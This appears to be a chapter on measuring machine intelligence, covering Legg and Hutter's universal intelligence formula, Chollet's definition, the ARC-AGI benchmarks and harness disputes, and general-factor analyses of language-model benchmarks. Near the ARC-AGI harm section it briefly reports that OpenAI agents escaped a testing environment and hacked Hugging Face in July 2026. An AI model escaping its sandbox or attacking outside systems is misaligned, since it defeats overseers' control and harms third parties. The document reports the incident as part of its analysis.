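The chess computer Deep Blue gets a very low score, because it does well in one fairly complex environment and badly in nearly all others. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have led to rewards would score higher. The highest score belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had devised earlier, which weighs every possible environment and every possible future before it acts. Legg and Hutter were unsure how people would score, because much of the human brain is specialised for human senses, and they wondered whether some learning algorithms might do nearly as well. This uncertainty makes it hard to use the formula to tell when a machine has surpassed humans.

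### How the choice of language changes the ranking

Suppose there are only three environments and two agents:

| Environment | K | Weight | A's value | B's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 1/4 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Second | 3 | 1/8 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Third | 5 | 1/32 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

score of A = 0.9 ÷ 4 + 0.2 ÷ 8 + 0.2 ÷ 32 = 0.256

score of B = 0.3 ÷ 4 + 0.9 ÷ 8 + 0.9 ÷ 32 = 0.216

A scores higher overall, although B does far better in two of the three environments. But the length of a program depends on the language it is written in, so the formula needs a reference machine, an idealised computer that fixes this language. On another machine, the first environment might take 5 bits to describe and the third only 2. The same agents would then score 0.103 for A and 0.347 for B.

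Any general-purpose computer can imitate any other by running an interpreter, so changing the machine changes K by at most the interpreter's length. This is the standard answer from defenders of Kolmogorov complexity, and it is reassuring when K is large and is itself the quantity of interest. But K is an exponent in the formula, so a small change in K can change a weight by a large factor. In the toy case, a change of 3 bits multiplied or divided a weight by eight, and a 100-bit interpreter would allow a factor of about 10³⁰.

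Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that the choice of reference machine can change an agent's score by almost the full range. If AIXI's first action is "left", they construct a machine that puts 99.9% of the weight on one environment, where going left first brings zero reward forever and any other first action brings the maximum reward forever. AIXI, which is the most intelligent agent possible on the original machine, then scores at most 0.001, while every agent that starts differently scores at least 0.999. With a related construction, any computable policy, including doing nothing, can score arbitrarily close to the maximum. Leike and Hutter called the measure "entirely subjective". *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) had already pointed out that the machine can be chosen so that a single environment determines almost the whole score.

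Häggström's rule needs no weights, because it requires the more intelligent agent to do at least as well as the other in every environment. But Leike and Hutter proved that for any two policies that behave differently, there is a computable environment that rewards one and punishes the other from their first difference onward. So no agent does at least as well in every computable environment as one that behaves differently, and the rule can compare them only after someone has narrowed the list of environments.

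These reference machines are contrived, as Leike and Hutter say. Legg and Hutter acknowledged in 2007 that rankings could change with the machine, but expected little difference for highly intelligent agents if everyone used a simple one. The later theorems do not refute this, but nobody has found a satisfactory test of which machines are natural. One attempt was to look for a stable average over all machines, based on how easily each can imitate the others, but no such average exists. Another option is to require that an ordinary machine can imitate the chosen one with a short program, but then someone has to choose the ordinary machine.

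The choice of reference machine matters less for pure prediction. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) explains that the predictions stop depending on the reference machine as a sequence gets longer. An agent is less protected from a bad choice of machine, because one bad action can be irreversible, and an agent that expects bad outcomes from the alternatives may never try them. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that extra exploration can ease this problem for AIXI. That improves the agent, but the score still depends on the reference machine as much as before.

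### Why nobody can calculate K

Even if everyone agreed on a reference machine, no program could calculate K for every object. Suppose one could. A second program could use it to go through all strings in order and print the first whose K exceeds a million bits. The second program might be only a few thousand bits long. This is a contradiction, because no program shorter than a million bits can print such a string. If the K-calculating program is itself very long, replacing the million with a larger number gives the same result.

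A researcher who has found a short program that outputs an object knows that K is no larger than the program's length. To show that no shorter program exists, the researcher would have to check all the shorter ones, but some of those run forever, and no general method can identify which.

Legg and Hutter replied that a definition differs from a test. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no regularity, though nobody can check a sequence for every possible regularity. If they had defined randomness as passing a fixed set of tests, someone could build a patterned sequence that passed them all. Similarly, someone could build an unintelligent system that passed a fixed set of intelligence tests. This is a good defence of the formula as mathematics, but the definition, though exact, is still not operational in Bridgman's sense.

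### An approximate test

Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, avoided calculating K by generating programs at random, one bit at a time, and using each program as an environment. Every extra bit halves the chance of drawing a particular program, so short programs turn up more often and need no separate weighting. Their reference machine was BF, a programming language with eight symbols. They discarded programs that took more than 1,000 steps to respond, and ran each of the others twice, once with its rewards reversed, so that an agent acting at random would score zero.

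Legg and Veness tested six simple agents, most of them on 10,000 sampled programs. In runs of 100,000 rounds, the agents finished in the order the researchers expected. From worst to best, these were an agent that acts at random, one that tracks only the average reward of each action, three versions of Q-learning (a standard method that learns how much each action is worth in each situation), and MC-AIXI, a workable approximation of AIXI. In shorter runs MC-AIXI ranked lower, apparently because its elaborate model of the world takes a long time to learn.

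Small changes to the machine, such as the number of symbols on its tape, made no qualitative difference to the results. This supports Legg and Hutter's hope that reasonable choices of machine give similar results, but all the variants were versions of BF, and Legg and Veness called their result "one data point". They also judged the test by whether it matched their own expectations, much as Binet's scale gained acceptance because it matched teachers' opinions. Experts can rank six simple learning programs with some confidence, but they have no such ranking to check the test against for machines that surpass them.

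### The goal inside the formula

The formula counts only reward, so a low score can mean that an agent lacks ability or that it has a different goal. Leike and Hutter describe a "twin sister" of AIXI that always seeks the lowest expected reward. Replacing every reward r with 1 − r turns one agent into the other, so both need the same skill at prediction and planning, but the twin gets the lowest possible score. Legg and Hutter accepted that an agent might be intelligent without any objective, but said that its intelligence would be "unobservable" and of no practical importance.

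This limits what the formula can contribute to the dispute over whether intelligence and goals are separable. In one sense it separates them completely, because the environments reward every outcome that a program can specify, and an agent with a high score must therefore be able to work towards an enormous variety of ends. But Legg and Hutter built this into the definition, so it is not evidence that engineers could produce such an agent. If a machine discovers that an environment rewards it for harming people, and refuses, the formula lowers its score. Mitchell could reasonably call the refusal a sign of intelligence, and nothing in the mathematics shows that she would be wrong. The formula also provides no evidence for or against her factual claim that broad competence will not develop without humane values.

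The formula also does not measure whether an advanced system will have goals of its own. A high score shows what an agent does when an environment supplies a reward. Legg and Hutter thought a more accurate version would have a separate "goal system" that judges the state of the world and rewards the agent, because an agent that controlled its own reward could award itself the maximum. Even then, the goal would come from outside the agent, so the test could not show what the system would pursue without a supplied goal.

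### Later repairs and uses

*Ultimate Intelligence Part I* (2015) proposes removing the choice of reference machine by using the universe itself as the machine. It measures a message's complexity by the volume of the smallest physical machine that can compute it. This measure is objective in principle, but a tester would still have to find the smallest machine.

A more practical repair is to measure complexity with Levin complexity, Kt, as Legg and Hutter had suggested. Kt adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length. This makes Kt computable, because once a search has found one program that works, it can abandon any other as soon as that program's length plus the logarithm of its running time exceeds the total for the first.

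Hernández-Orallo (2026), in *Artificiality's First Exam*, built a test on this idea with small language models as reference machines. Programs in this test are English phrases, and a phrase is longer in bits when the model assigns it a lower probability given the problem. For example, one sequence begins H, H, L, B, B, C, N, O, F, the first letters of the chemical elements in order. A hint such as "chemical elements" takes few bits and is enough to continue the sequence, so the item is easy.

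With Qwen3-14B as the reference model, 51 of 151 generated items passed every check. Twelve language models then took the test. Difficulty and success had a rank correlation of −0.79, and the models' estimated abilities correlated at 0.76 with an index that the research organisation Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. The strongest model's estimated success rate fell below one in three at about 190 bits, and the hardest item was rated at 380 bits, so the test can assign a difficulty to problems that no current model reliably solves. The results still depend on the choice of reference machine, since a smaller model from the same family could certify only 32 items and rated many of them as harder. The test also consists entirely of sequences, so it never requires a system to act, a limitation that Legg and Hutter had criticised in a predecessor.

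*Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025), which relates intelligence to energy use, calls Legg and Hutter's formula "practically uncomputable". It keeps the weighted sum but applies it to a finite list of tasks, so someone has to choose the tasks and the weights. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (2025) points out that any such sum assumes that success in very different environments can be added. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the original formula's emphasis on performance in many environments but rejects its appeal to Occam's razor.

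Legg and Hutter themselves now use the formula loosely. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), which they co-wrote with others, calls the measure "hypothetical" and its use there "not literal". The report sets no threshold score for AGI or superintelligence. It describes superintelligence as a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. That comparison would be hard to carry out, but it does not need K.

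### The formula as a hazard variable

A regulator who wanted to use universal intelligence as a toxicologist uses dose would need to measure it before any harm occurred. Sampling can give a rough estimate for simple agents, but no one can compute the exact value for any system.

The link between score and harm is even weaker. The formula gives most weight to environments with short descriptions, whether or not they contain anything like a power grid or a government. If the shortest description of a world with people in it is 1,000 bits long, that world's weight is 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. Two agents could behave in opposite ways in that world and identically everywhere else, and their scores would differ by less than 10⁻³⁰⁰. Agents with more general ability might still be more dangerous, as Legg and Hutter suggest when they call high scorers "extremely powerful", but researchers would have to establish that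 by other means.

The meaning of a legal threshold between 0 and 1 would depend on the reference machine, so a developer and a regulator could both apply the formula correctly and get different scores for the same system. An experiment could help settle a dispute over one of the toxicologist's factors of ten, but no known experiment would show which reference machine is right.

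## Chollet's measure of intelligence and the ARC-AGI tests

Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), published two years after his essay against the intelligence explosion, rejects Legg and Hutter's attempt to place every possible agent on one absolute scale. It proposes measuring intelligence only over a chosen range of tasks, and argues that the tasks that matter to humans are the only range anyone can yet assess.

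### Skill and skill acquisition

AI researchers had usually compared machines with people by how well each did a particular task, such as chess. Chollet thought that skill at a task indicated intelligence in people but not in machines. A person who plays chess well must have learned it, using an ability that could also be used to learn many other things. A developer can give a machine the same skill by writing knowledge of the game into it or supplying almost unlimited practice. Chollet calls this "buying" skill. The machine's high score then reflects what its developers put in, and is little evidence of how it would handle something they had not prepared it for.

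Chollet therefore separates intelligence from the skill it produces. In his framework, an intelligent system studies a task and writes a "skill program", which then performs the task without further help. For example, software that trains neural networks to play games is an intelligent system, but a trained network that plays one game is only a skill program, however well it plays. A system is more intelligent if it needs less prior knowledge and less experience to reach a given level of skill at unfamiliar tasks.

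### The formula

In slightly simplified notation, Chollet's definition is:

intelligence = average over tasks of [ω × θ × Σ p(C) × GD ÷ (P + E)]

The scope is the set of tasks over which the tester wants to measure intelligence. For each task, θ is the level of skill that counts as solving it, and ω is how much the tester values solving it. C is a curriculum, one possible course of training, and p(C) is its probability. The sum includes only the curricula that bring the system up to θ, so a system that learns the task only some of the time scores lower.

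The other three terms use Kolmogorov complexity, as Legg and Hutter's formula does. Each is a number of bits divided by the length of the shortest program that solves the task:

- P, for priors, is the part of that program that the system's starting state already supplies.
- E, for experience, is the relevant information that training offered the system, counting only what was still new to it at each step. A slow learner has a higher E, because the same lesson stays new to it for longer.
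- GD, for generalisation difficulty, is the part of the solution still missing for someone who has both the system's starting state and the shortest program that did perfectly in training.

Chollet illustrates generalisation difficulty with points on a line. A program learns from two points, one at −0.75 labelled "false" and one at 0.15 labelled "true". One of the shortest rules that fits both is "true if the number is above zero". This rule gets a third point wrong, because the point is at −0.1 and its label is "true". A longer program that stored both training points and copied the label of the nearer one would have got it right. The shorter rule left out information that wasn't needed to fit the training points but was needed to label the new one.

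Suppose that the shortest solution to some task is 1,000 bits long, and that two learners both reach the required skill every time. The first starts with little relevant knowledge and the second with most of the answer:

| | P | E | GD | GD ÷ (P + E) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First learner | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 1.50 |
| Second learner | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

The first learner scores about 18 times higher, although the two are equally good at the task. The second learner's knowledge lowers its score in two ways, by raising P and by lowering GD. A system that started with the complete solution would score zero.

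No one can compute this exactly for any real system. Every term in the fraction requires the shortest program for something, which no general method can find. To test a language model, one would also have to work out how much of each solution is contained in its billions of numerical settings. Chollet concedes that it would be "generally impractical to fully quantify prior knowledge". The choice of programming language probably matters less than in Legg and Hutter's formula, because complexity appears here in ratios and not in an exponent. It could still distort the result for tasks with short solutions. Chollet also acknowledges that the values of ω are subjective.

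### Puzzles in place of the formula

Chollet got around the problem by holding most of the terms roughly constant. If every test-taker starts with the same knowledge and gets the same few examples of an unfamiliar task, whoever solves more tasks must be using that information better. The share of tasks solved then becomes a proxy for the formula.

Chollet built the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), now called ARC-AGI-1, on this principle. Each puzzle shows about three pairs of coloured grids, each pair an input and its output, and then a new input for which the solver has to draw the output. In one puzzle, the solver has to infer from three examples the unstated rule, which is to complete a symmetrical pattern, and then fill in the missing squares. If the left half of a row runs blue, red, green, the right half must run green, red, blue. Every square has to be correct, and the solver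 gets three attempts.

The puzzles use no words or cultural symbols. The only prior knowledge they require is what developmental psychologists call core knowledge, which consists of ideas about objects, goals, small numbers and simple geometry that infants seem to have from birth or soon after. The original set had 400 training puzzles and 600 for evaluation, of which Chollet kept 200 private.

The proxy depends on the assumption that test-takers start with equal prior knowledge. Chollet wrote that nobody should use such a test on AI systems with more prior knowledge than it assumes. Language models learn from vast amounts of human writing, so by that rule ARC was never a fair test of the models later tested on it. He also wrote that success on a good benchmark of general intelligence should have a known statistical relationship with success on real-world tasks, that different researchers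 who test the same system should reach the same conclusion, and that it should be impossible to practise for the benchmark.

### Practice and the first two versions

The puzzles remained difficult for AI systems for several years. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the winner of the first competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the private set by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. The foundation, which Chollet co-founded with Mike Knoop, ran a larger competition in 2024. The best score was 53.5%, from a method that keeps training a model while it takes the test. "Reasoning" models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, then made rapid progress.

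ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the coloured grids but required solvers to combine rules or apply them in sequence. The average time people needed rose from about 30 seconds to 300. The winners of that year's competition, which limited computing power, scored 24%. By July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had scored 97.5% on the first version and 90.4% on the second, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

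The foundation suspects that some of this progress came from training on similar puzzles. A developer can have a model invent puzzles in the ARC style, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning, and can repeat this millions of times. The foundation cites a test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think in which the prompt presented the grids as plain numbers and did not mention ARC. In its reasoning, the model still called 3 green and 6 magenta, which matches ARC's colour code. This is good evidence that ARC puzzles were in the training data, but it does not show how much they raised the model's score.

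A specialised model can also do well on ARC puzzles without any broad ability. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a model with 75 million numerical settings, tiny by current standards, that the company trained from scratch on ARC data. Training the model and generating its answers took about four hours in total on one chip. Cognizant reports that it solved about 76% of the public evaluation puzzles in ARC-AGI 1 and 17% of those in ARC-AGI 2. The model was never trained to do anything else, so a score of 76% on the ARC-AGI 1 puzzles cannot by itself be evidence of general intelligence.

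### Counting actions in ARC-AGI-3

The third version, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 squares in 16 colours and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a square. The prompt for AI systems says that this is a game and that the goal is to win. The player has to discover everything else, including what the keys do and what counts as winning. The foundation keeps 110 of the 135 games private, and deliberately made these harder than the public ones and different in kind.

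Ten members of the public tried each game at a test centre in San Francisco. The foundation kept a game only if at least two of them finished it, and many games were finished by six or more. Its statement that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that at least two people solved each one, not that a typical person could solve them all.

*ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's earlier report, expected the new scoring to allow the first formal comparison of how efficiently humans and AI systems learn. The score for each level is:

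level score = (human actions ÷ AI actions)²

The human figure is roughly the median number of actions taken by players who completed the level. An AI that needs 100 actions where the human needed 10 gets 1%, not 10%. An AI that beats the human figure earns only a small bonus. Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the first level is worth 1/15 of the score and the last is worth 5/15.

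Suppose an AI matches the human on the first two levels, takes twice as many actions on the third, and never finishes the fourth:

game score = (1 × 1 + 2 × 1 + 3 × 0.25) ÷ 15 = 25%

The square is meant to penalise systems that try moves blindly until something works. It is also a convention, and it can change which system ranks first. Suppose one system's efficiency is 0.9 in one game and 0.1 in another, and a second system's is 0.55 in both. The second has the higher plain average (0.55 to 0.50), but the first has the higher average after squaring (0.41 to 0.30). The number of actions is on a ratio scale, but nothing in the games shows which function of it corresponds to intelligence.

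The foundation has already changed the scoring rules once. The original rules compared AI systems with the second-best of the ten human players and gave no credit for beating that player. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported scores under those rules of 0.37% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 0.25% for Claude Opus 4.6. In the April revision of the foundation's paper, Opus 4.6 leads with 0.50% and Gemini has 0.40%. These scores are so close to zero that their order means little.

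Only moves in the game count as actions. As *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out, a system can reason for as long as it likes between moves without lowering its score. The test therefore measures how efficiently a system uses its experience of the game, but not its use of time, energy or money. Chollet's 2019 formula also leaves these out, so the test follows it in at least this respect.

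### The harness dispute

In March, the foundation said that it would measure official scores without a harness, because a truly general system should not need people to prepare it for a new task. It had good evidence for this policy from researchers at Duke University, who had built a harness while looking at three of the public games. On a variant of one public game, Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% with the harness and zero without it. On another public game, it scored zero either way. The harness contained human strategies that worked in only some games.

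The foundation also concluded from this experiment that models had no difficulty seeing the grid. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* disputes this, claiming in its subtitle that perception, not planning, governs performance on the test. If that is right, the score partly measures how well a model reads a large table of numbers, a skill the designers had tried not to test.

Scores stayed low for several months. Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* lists 0.43% for GPT-5.5, 1.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In July, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%. The foundation attributed the improvement to better logical reasoning. However, Anthropic had developed the model after the format became public, and the researcher Guanghan Ning found a much smaller improvement over Opus 4.8 on his own private set of puzzle games. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a game built from common mechanics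 before making its first move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thought this pattern was consistent with practice on similar games, though his test cannot show what Anthropic trained on.

A few days later, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) objected to the official setup, which discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every action, so the model continued each game without most of what it had worked out. OpenAI reran the test with two settings from its ordinary service for programmers. One kept the reasoning from move to move, and the other summarised old material instead of cutting it off. GPT-5.6 Sol then solved all six levels of a game in which no model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*,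 its overall score was 38.3%, which put it ahead of Opus 5 instead of far behind.

Chollet accepted much of the objection. He said that harnesses built for the benchmark, or containing knowledge of it, were still not allowed, but that general settings available to every customer were fair. He acknowledged that using different settings for different companies made comparison harder, but thought this was acceptable if testers clearly reported the settings and the cost.

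By September the foundation had two official setups. Its Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model has to choose which notes to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness uses the memory features that the model's own developer designed. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published on 3 September 2026, gives results for both on the semi-private games, at six settings for how much the model reasons:

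| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The headline figures, 62.7% and 99.9%, are the best scores on each harness and come from different levels of effort. At low effort, changing only the harness changes the score by about 80 percentage points. The 99.9% run also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with about $26,000 for the 62.7% run.

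*Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) overstates the harness's role. OpenAI had already given GPT-5.6 Sol the same kind of memory in July, and that model reached 38.3%. The comparison is rough because OpenAI ran that test and ARC Prize ran the one that produced 99.9%, but most of the gap presumably comes from the newer model. The score depends on both the model and the harness, just as an exam result depends partly on whether the examiners allow notes.

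Bridgman would have said that the two harnesses measure different quantities, because they give different numbers. Such differences can change how systems rank and whether they pass the test. Astra comes first on both harnesses, but GPT-5.6 Sol was far behind Opus 5 on one setup and ahead of it on another. The foundation says that a system beats ARC-AGI-3 when it matches human efficiency on games it has never seen, and Astra meets this threshold on only one of the two harnesses.

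The cause of the disagreement is at least known, and anyone can repeat the test with the reasoning kept or discarded. The shared interface is clearly better for comparing companies' models. For a hazard warning, the score from the setup customers will use, or from the strongest one available to them, is more relevant. The EPA similarly calculates exposure from what people drink, rather than from what they would drink under standard conditions.

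### The "AGI era"

Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that AGI had arrived. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters at Astra's launch that it was "not unreasonable" to feel that the AGI era had begun. He had pointed to the ARC-AGI-3 result. ARC Prize itself called the result a major milestone but said "we are not claiming that it is AGI".

The ARC Prize Foundation defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Even perfect play shows this ability only for the skills the games require. The foundation notes that the games have fixed rules and definite endings, unlike most of the real world. It had already said when it launched ARC-AGI-3, before seeing the result, that a perfect score would not prove AGI.

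Researchers who spoke to Information Age were more critical. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales expected people to find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. He doubted that there will ever be a single test for AGI, since the G stands for "general". Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney argued that the public evidence could not establish AGI, because no definition or construct is stable enough to judge it against. She questioned OpenAI's phrase "generally smarter than humans", asking which humans, smarter at what, and with which tools and memory. The two Astra scores show why the question about tools and memory matters. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently dismissed AGI as a poorly defined and irrelevant marketing term, while adding that it was "sort of" here.

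Johnson's argument also counts against confident claims that Astra is not AGI. Walsh's test is easier to apply, because anyone can look for the trivial failures he predicts. But a few such failures would rule out AGI only for people who think AGI must have no gaps.

In Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*, Chollet said that any rapid improvement in scores would represent real progress towards AGI. The best score then rose from 0.50% to 99.9% in under six months, or to 62.7% under the stricter conditions. By his standard, this was real progress, and ARC Prize agreed. The foundation had also expected AI systems to keep needing many more actions than people, even in games they could solve. Instead, with the Provider Adapter harness and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many per level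 on average.

ARC Prize had no successor test ready. It said in September that it was exploring how to test open-ended innovation and the ability of AI systems to improve themselves. OpenAI has since released newer models, and Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #197* calls GPT-6.2 Astra the latest frontier model, but scores on the Provider Adapter harness leave almost no room for a newer model to improve.

### A critic's own measure

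Chollet's definition weakens one objection to the risk argument because it gives "more intelligent than humans" a definite meaning, at least once somebody has chosen the tasks and their values. Chollet wrote in the 2019 paper that systems could learn more efficiently than people or over a broader range, and that their intelligence would then exceed ours. This is close to premise 1 of the risk argument, but premise 1 also claims that someone will probably build such systems.

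But the definition does not settle what "intelligence" should mean. Chollet says that his is one of many valid definitions and that he does not expect a consensus. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a critique written as a dialogue, accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that everything people ordinarily mean by the word reduces to it. Mitchell could likewise doubt that common sense and social judgement reduce to efficient learning.

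The tests also stop at about the human level, which limits their use in arguments about superintelligence. A system that needed a hundredth of the actions a person needs would score barely higher than one that needed slightly fewer. Like Bridgman with his pressure gauges, ARC Prize needs a new instrument for the range it has reached. So far, it has designed each new test to be easy for humans and hard for current AI, so AI systems start near the bottom. No common scale connects the versions, and a fall from 90% on one to 0.5% on the next does not mean that any system became less intelligent.

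Chollet has therefore defined intelligence precisely, but only partly solved the problem of measuring it. No one can compute the quantity he defines, so the ARC-AGI tests stand in for it. The argument for using them this way depends on test-takers having equal prior knowledge and no practice at the tasks, and neither condition clearly holds for frontier models.

### ARC-AGI scores and harm

Nobody has measured how the risk of harm changes with an ARC-AGI score. The games contain nothing dangerous. Researchers would need to establish the statistical link between scores and real-world tasks that Chollet asked for in 2019 before they could look for a link between scores and real-world harm.

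His definition makes such a link harder to find because it deliberately discounts knowledge. A bank under cyberattack suffers the same harm whether the attacking system worked out the method from three examples or learned it from millions. The second system could score much lower on his formula and be just as destructive. Premise 6 of the risk argument concerns what a system can do in a conflict with people, which depends on its skill, whatever the source.

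Efficient learning could still matter for safety testing. Developers usually check a model for a list of known dangerous skills. A system that quickly masters unfamiliar environments may acquire a dangerous skill after the check, so a high ARC-AGI score is a reason to trust the results less. This argument is plausible, but it does not establish how much risk rises with the score or what score should prompt action.

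The tests are even less informative about goals. The foundation lists goal-setting among the abilities that ARC-AGI-3 measures, but the designers decide what counts as winning, and the prompt includes an instruction to win. A model that plays well has worked out the goal the designers chose. Chollet likewise assumes in his formula that the system is trying to become skilled, and he doesn't try to explain why it would.

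A low score does not guarantee safety either. Information Age reports that in July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. At the start of that month, no model had an official ARC-AGI-3 score above 7.8%.

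## Capability scores from test batteries and task length

ARC-AGI-3 tests one kind of ability with one kind of game. Other researchers measure AI systems more broadly, either by combining scores from many tests or by finding the longest tasks a system can finish. Both methods produce a single number. For a battery of tests, one number is a fair summary only if systems that do well on one test usually do well on the others. Psychologists have studied whether this is true of people for more than a century.

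### The general factor in people

In 1904 the British psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests look unrelated. Psychologists call this pattern the positive manifold. Spearman explained it by proposing that every test draws on a single quantity, which he called *g*, for general intelligence.

The general factor is the single statistical dimension that best summarises scores on many tests. One way to find it is principal component analysis, which looks for the weighted combination of scores that preserves as much as possible of the variation among test-takers. If k tests all correlate with one another at the same level r, this first component accounts for the following share of the total variance:

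share = (1 + (k − 1) × r) ÷ k

The first principal component accounts for 8% of the variance in scores on twelve uncorrelated tests, and 54% if every pair of tests correlates at 0.5. In human test batteries, its share is usually between 40% and 60%. A large share shows that the tests are highly correlated, but not why.

Spearman thought the cause was a kind of mental energy. In 1916 Godfrey Thomson offered an explanation that needs no general ability at all. Suppose the mind contains 100 small, unrelated abilities, and each test draws on 60 of them at random. Two tests will then have about 36 abilities in common, and their scores will correlate at 36/60, or 0.6. Twelve such tests would produce a first component with 63% of the variance, although nothing in this imaginary mind corresponds to it. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, calls the statistical pattern "psychometric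 g" and the supposed cause "psychological g". (This is David Krakauer of the Santa Fe Institute, not John Krakauer, who convened the working group with Mitchell.)

The difference affects predictions about untested abilities. If one underlying capacity drives every score, improving it should improve those abilities too. If the general factor only summarises the tests in the battery, abilities outside the battery may behave differently.

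A general factor can also be strong when ability is low. If three programs score 10%, 20% and 30% on every test, the first component explains all the variance even though all three score low.

### The general factor in language models

In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2023) looked for the same pattern in the public scores of 591 language models on 12 tests. The tests covered mathematics, commonsense reasoning, reading, and knowledge of subjects such as law and medicine. Every pair of tests correlated positively, at 0.73 on average, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 in people. The general factor accounted for 66% of the variance.

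Part of the difference between models and people comes from the tests. Models do not get tired, so researchers can give them thousands of questions. This makes their scores very reliable, and reliable scores correlate more strongly than noisy ones. The battery was also narrow, with no test of spatial ability, so Ilić and Gignac called their factor "artificial general ability" instead of AGI. They left open whether the factor reflects intelligence or only achievement, a distinction close to Chollet's between intelligence and skill.

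Krakauer asked how the pattern changed over time. He collected scores for 39 models from 2019 to 2025 on 14 benchmarks, with more than half of the possible scores missing. Only 19 models had scores on all five of his core benchmarks, and for these the first component explained 90% of the variance. He then divided the models by release date and repeated the analysis with four benchmarks:

| Period | Models | Variance explained by first component |
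|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

Krakauer suggests that models began to specialise as developers added reasoning and tools. But the last period has only four models, too few for his significance test, so the 64% is weak evidence. Also, when every model scores close to the maximum on a benchmark, the remaining differences are partly noise, which lowers correlations. A somewhat better comparison uses five benchmarks and seven models from each of the two middle periods. The first component's share fell from 92% to 77% between those periods, which is consistent with specialisation, but seven models are still very few.

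He also subtracted the first component from the scores and found that most of the remaining correlations were negative, averaging −0.24. He interprets this as a trade-off in which models gain one ability partly at the expense of another, but the subtraction creates negative correlations by itself. His five benchmarks contribute almost equally to the first component, so each model's five remaining scores must add up to roughly zero, and a model that is above average on one must be below average on others. If the five scores are equally variable, their average correlation has to be −1/4, so −0.24 is no evidence of a trade-off. The correlations between individual pairs are more informative. Competition mathematics and graduate-level science, for example, still correlated at 0.59 after the subtraction.

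In a sample that spans several years, test scores can also correlate because newer AI models are better at nearly everything. Similarly, shoe size correlates with vocabulary among children aged five to fifteen because both increase with age. When Krakauer removed the trend over time, the first component's share fell from 90% to 77%, though every correlation remained positive.

Larger and more recent samples show no sign that the general factor has split into several. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed 96 configurations with complete scores on twelve benchmarks from a public leaderboard as of 6 July 2026. Each configuration was a model at one reasoning-effort setting. The first component explained 79% of the variance, and a standard statistical test found no second factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) also found a single factor,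 which explained 75% of the variance across 156 models and ten benchmarks. In Zhu's data, too, the leading factor rose with release date. Removing the date trend reduced the factor's share of the variance common to the benchmarks from 75% to 60%, but with so few models the true reduction could be anything from zero to about 33 percentage points.

Nobody has established what produces the general factor in AI models. Size is one candidate, since Ilić and Gignac found that general ability correlated at 0.54 with a model's number of parameters, the numerical settings it learns in training. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, expects the first principal component to mostly reflect size, and prefers factor analysis, which separates what benchmarks share from what is specific to each. Krakauer mentions two other possible explanations: models learn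 from much the same internet text, and developers try to raise scores on the same published benchmarks. If this targeting of benchmarks is the main cause, there is little reason to expect untested abilities to improve as well.

### A definition of AGI from human testing

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) counts a system as AGI if its mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. The paper's 33 authors include Yoshua Bengio, who has warned of catastrophic risk, and Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models. They took the structure of their measure from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from a century of factor analyses of people's test scores. The theory places general intelligence at the top of a hierarchy, broad abilities such as memory and reasoning below it, and many narrow skills at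 the bottom.

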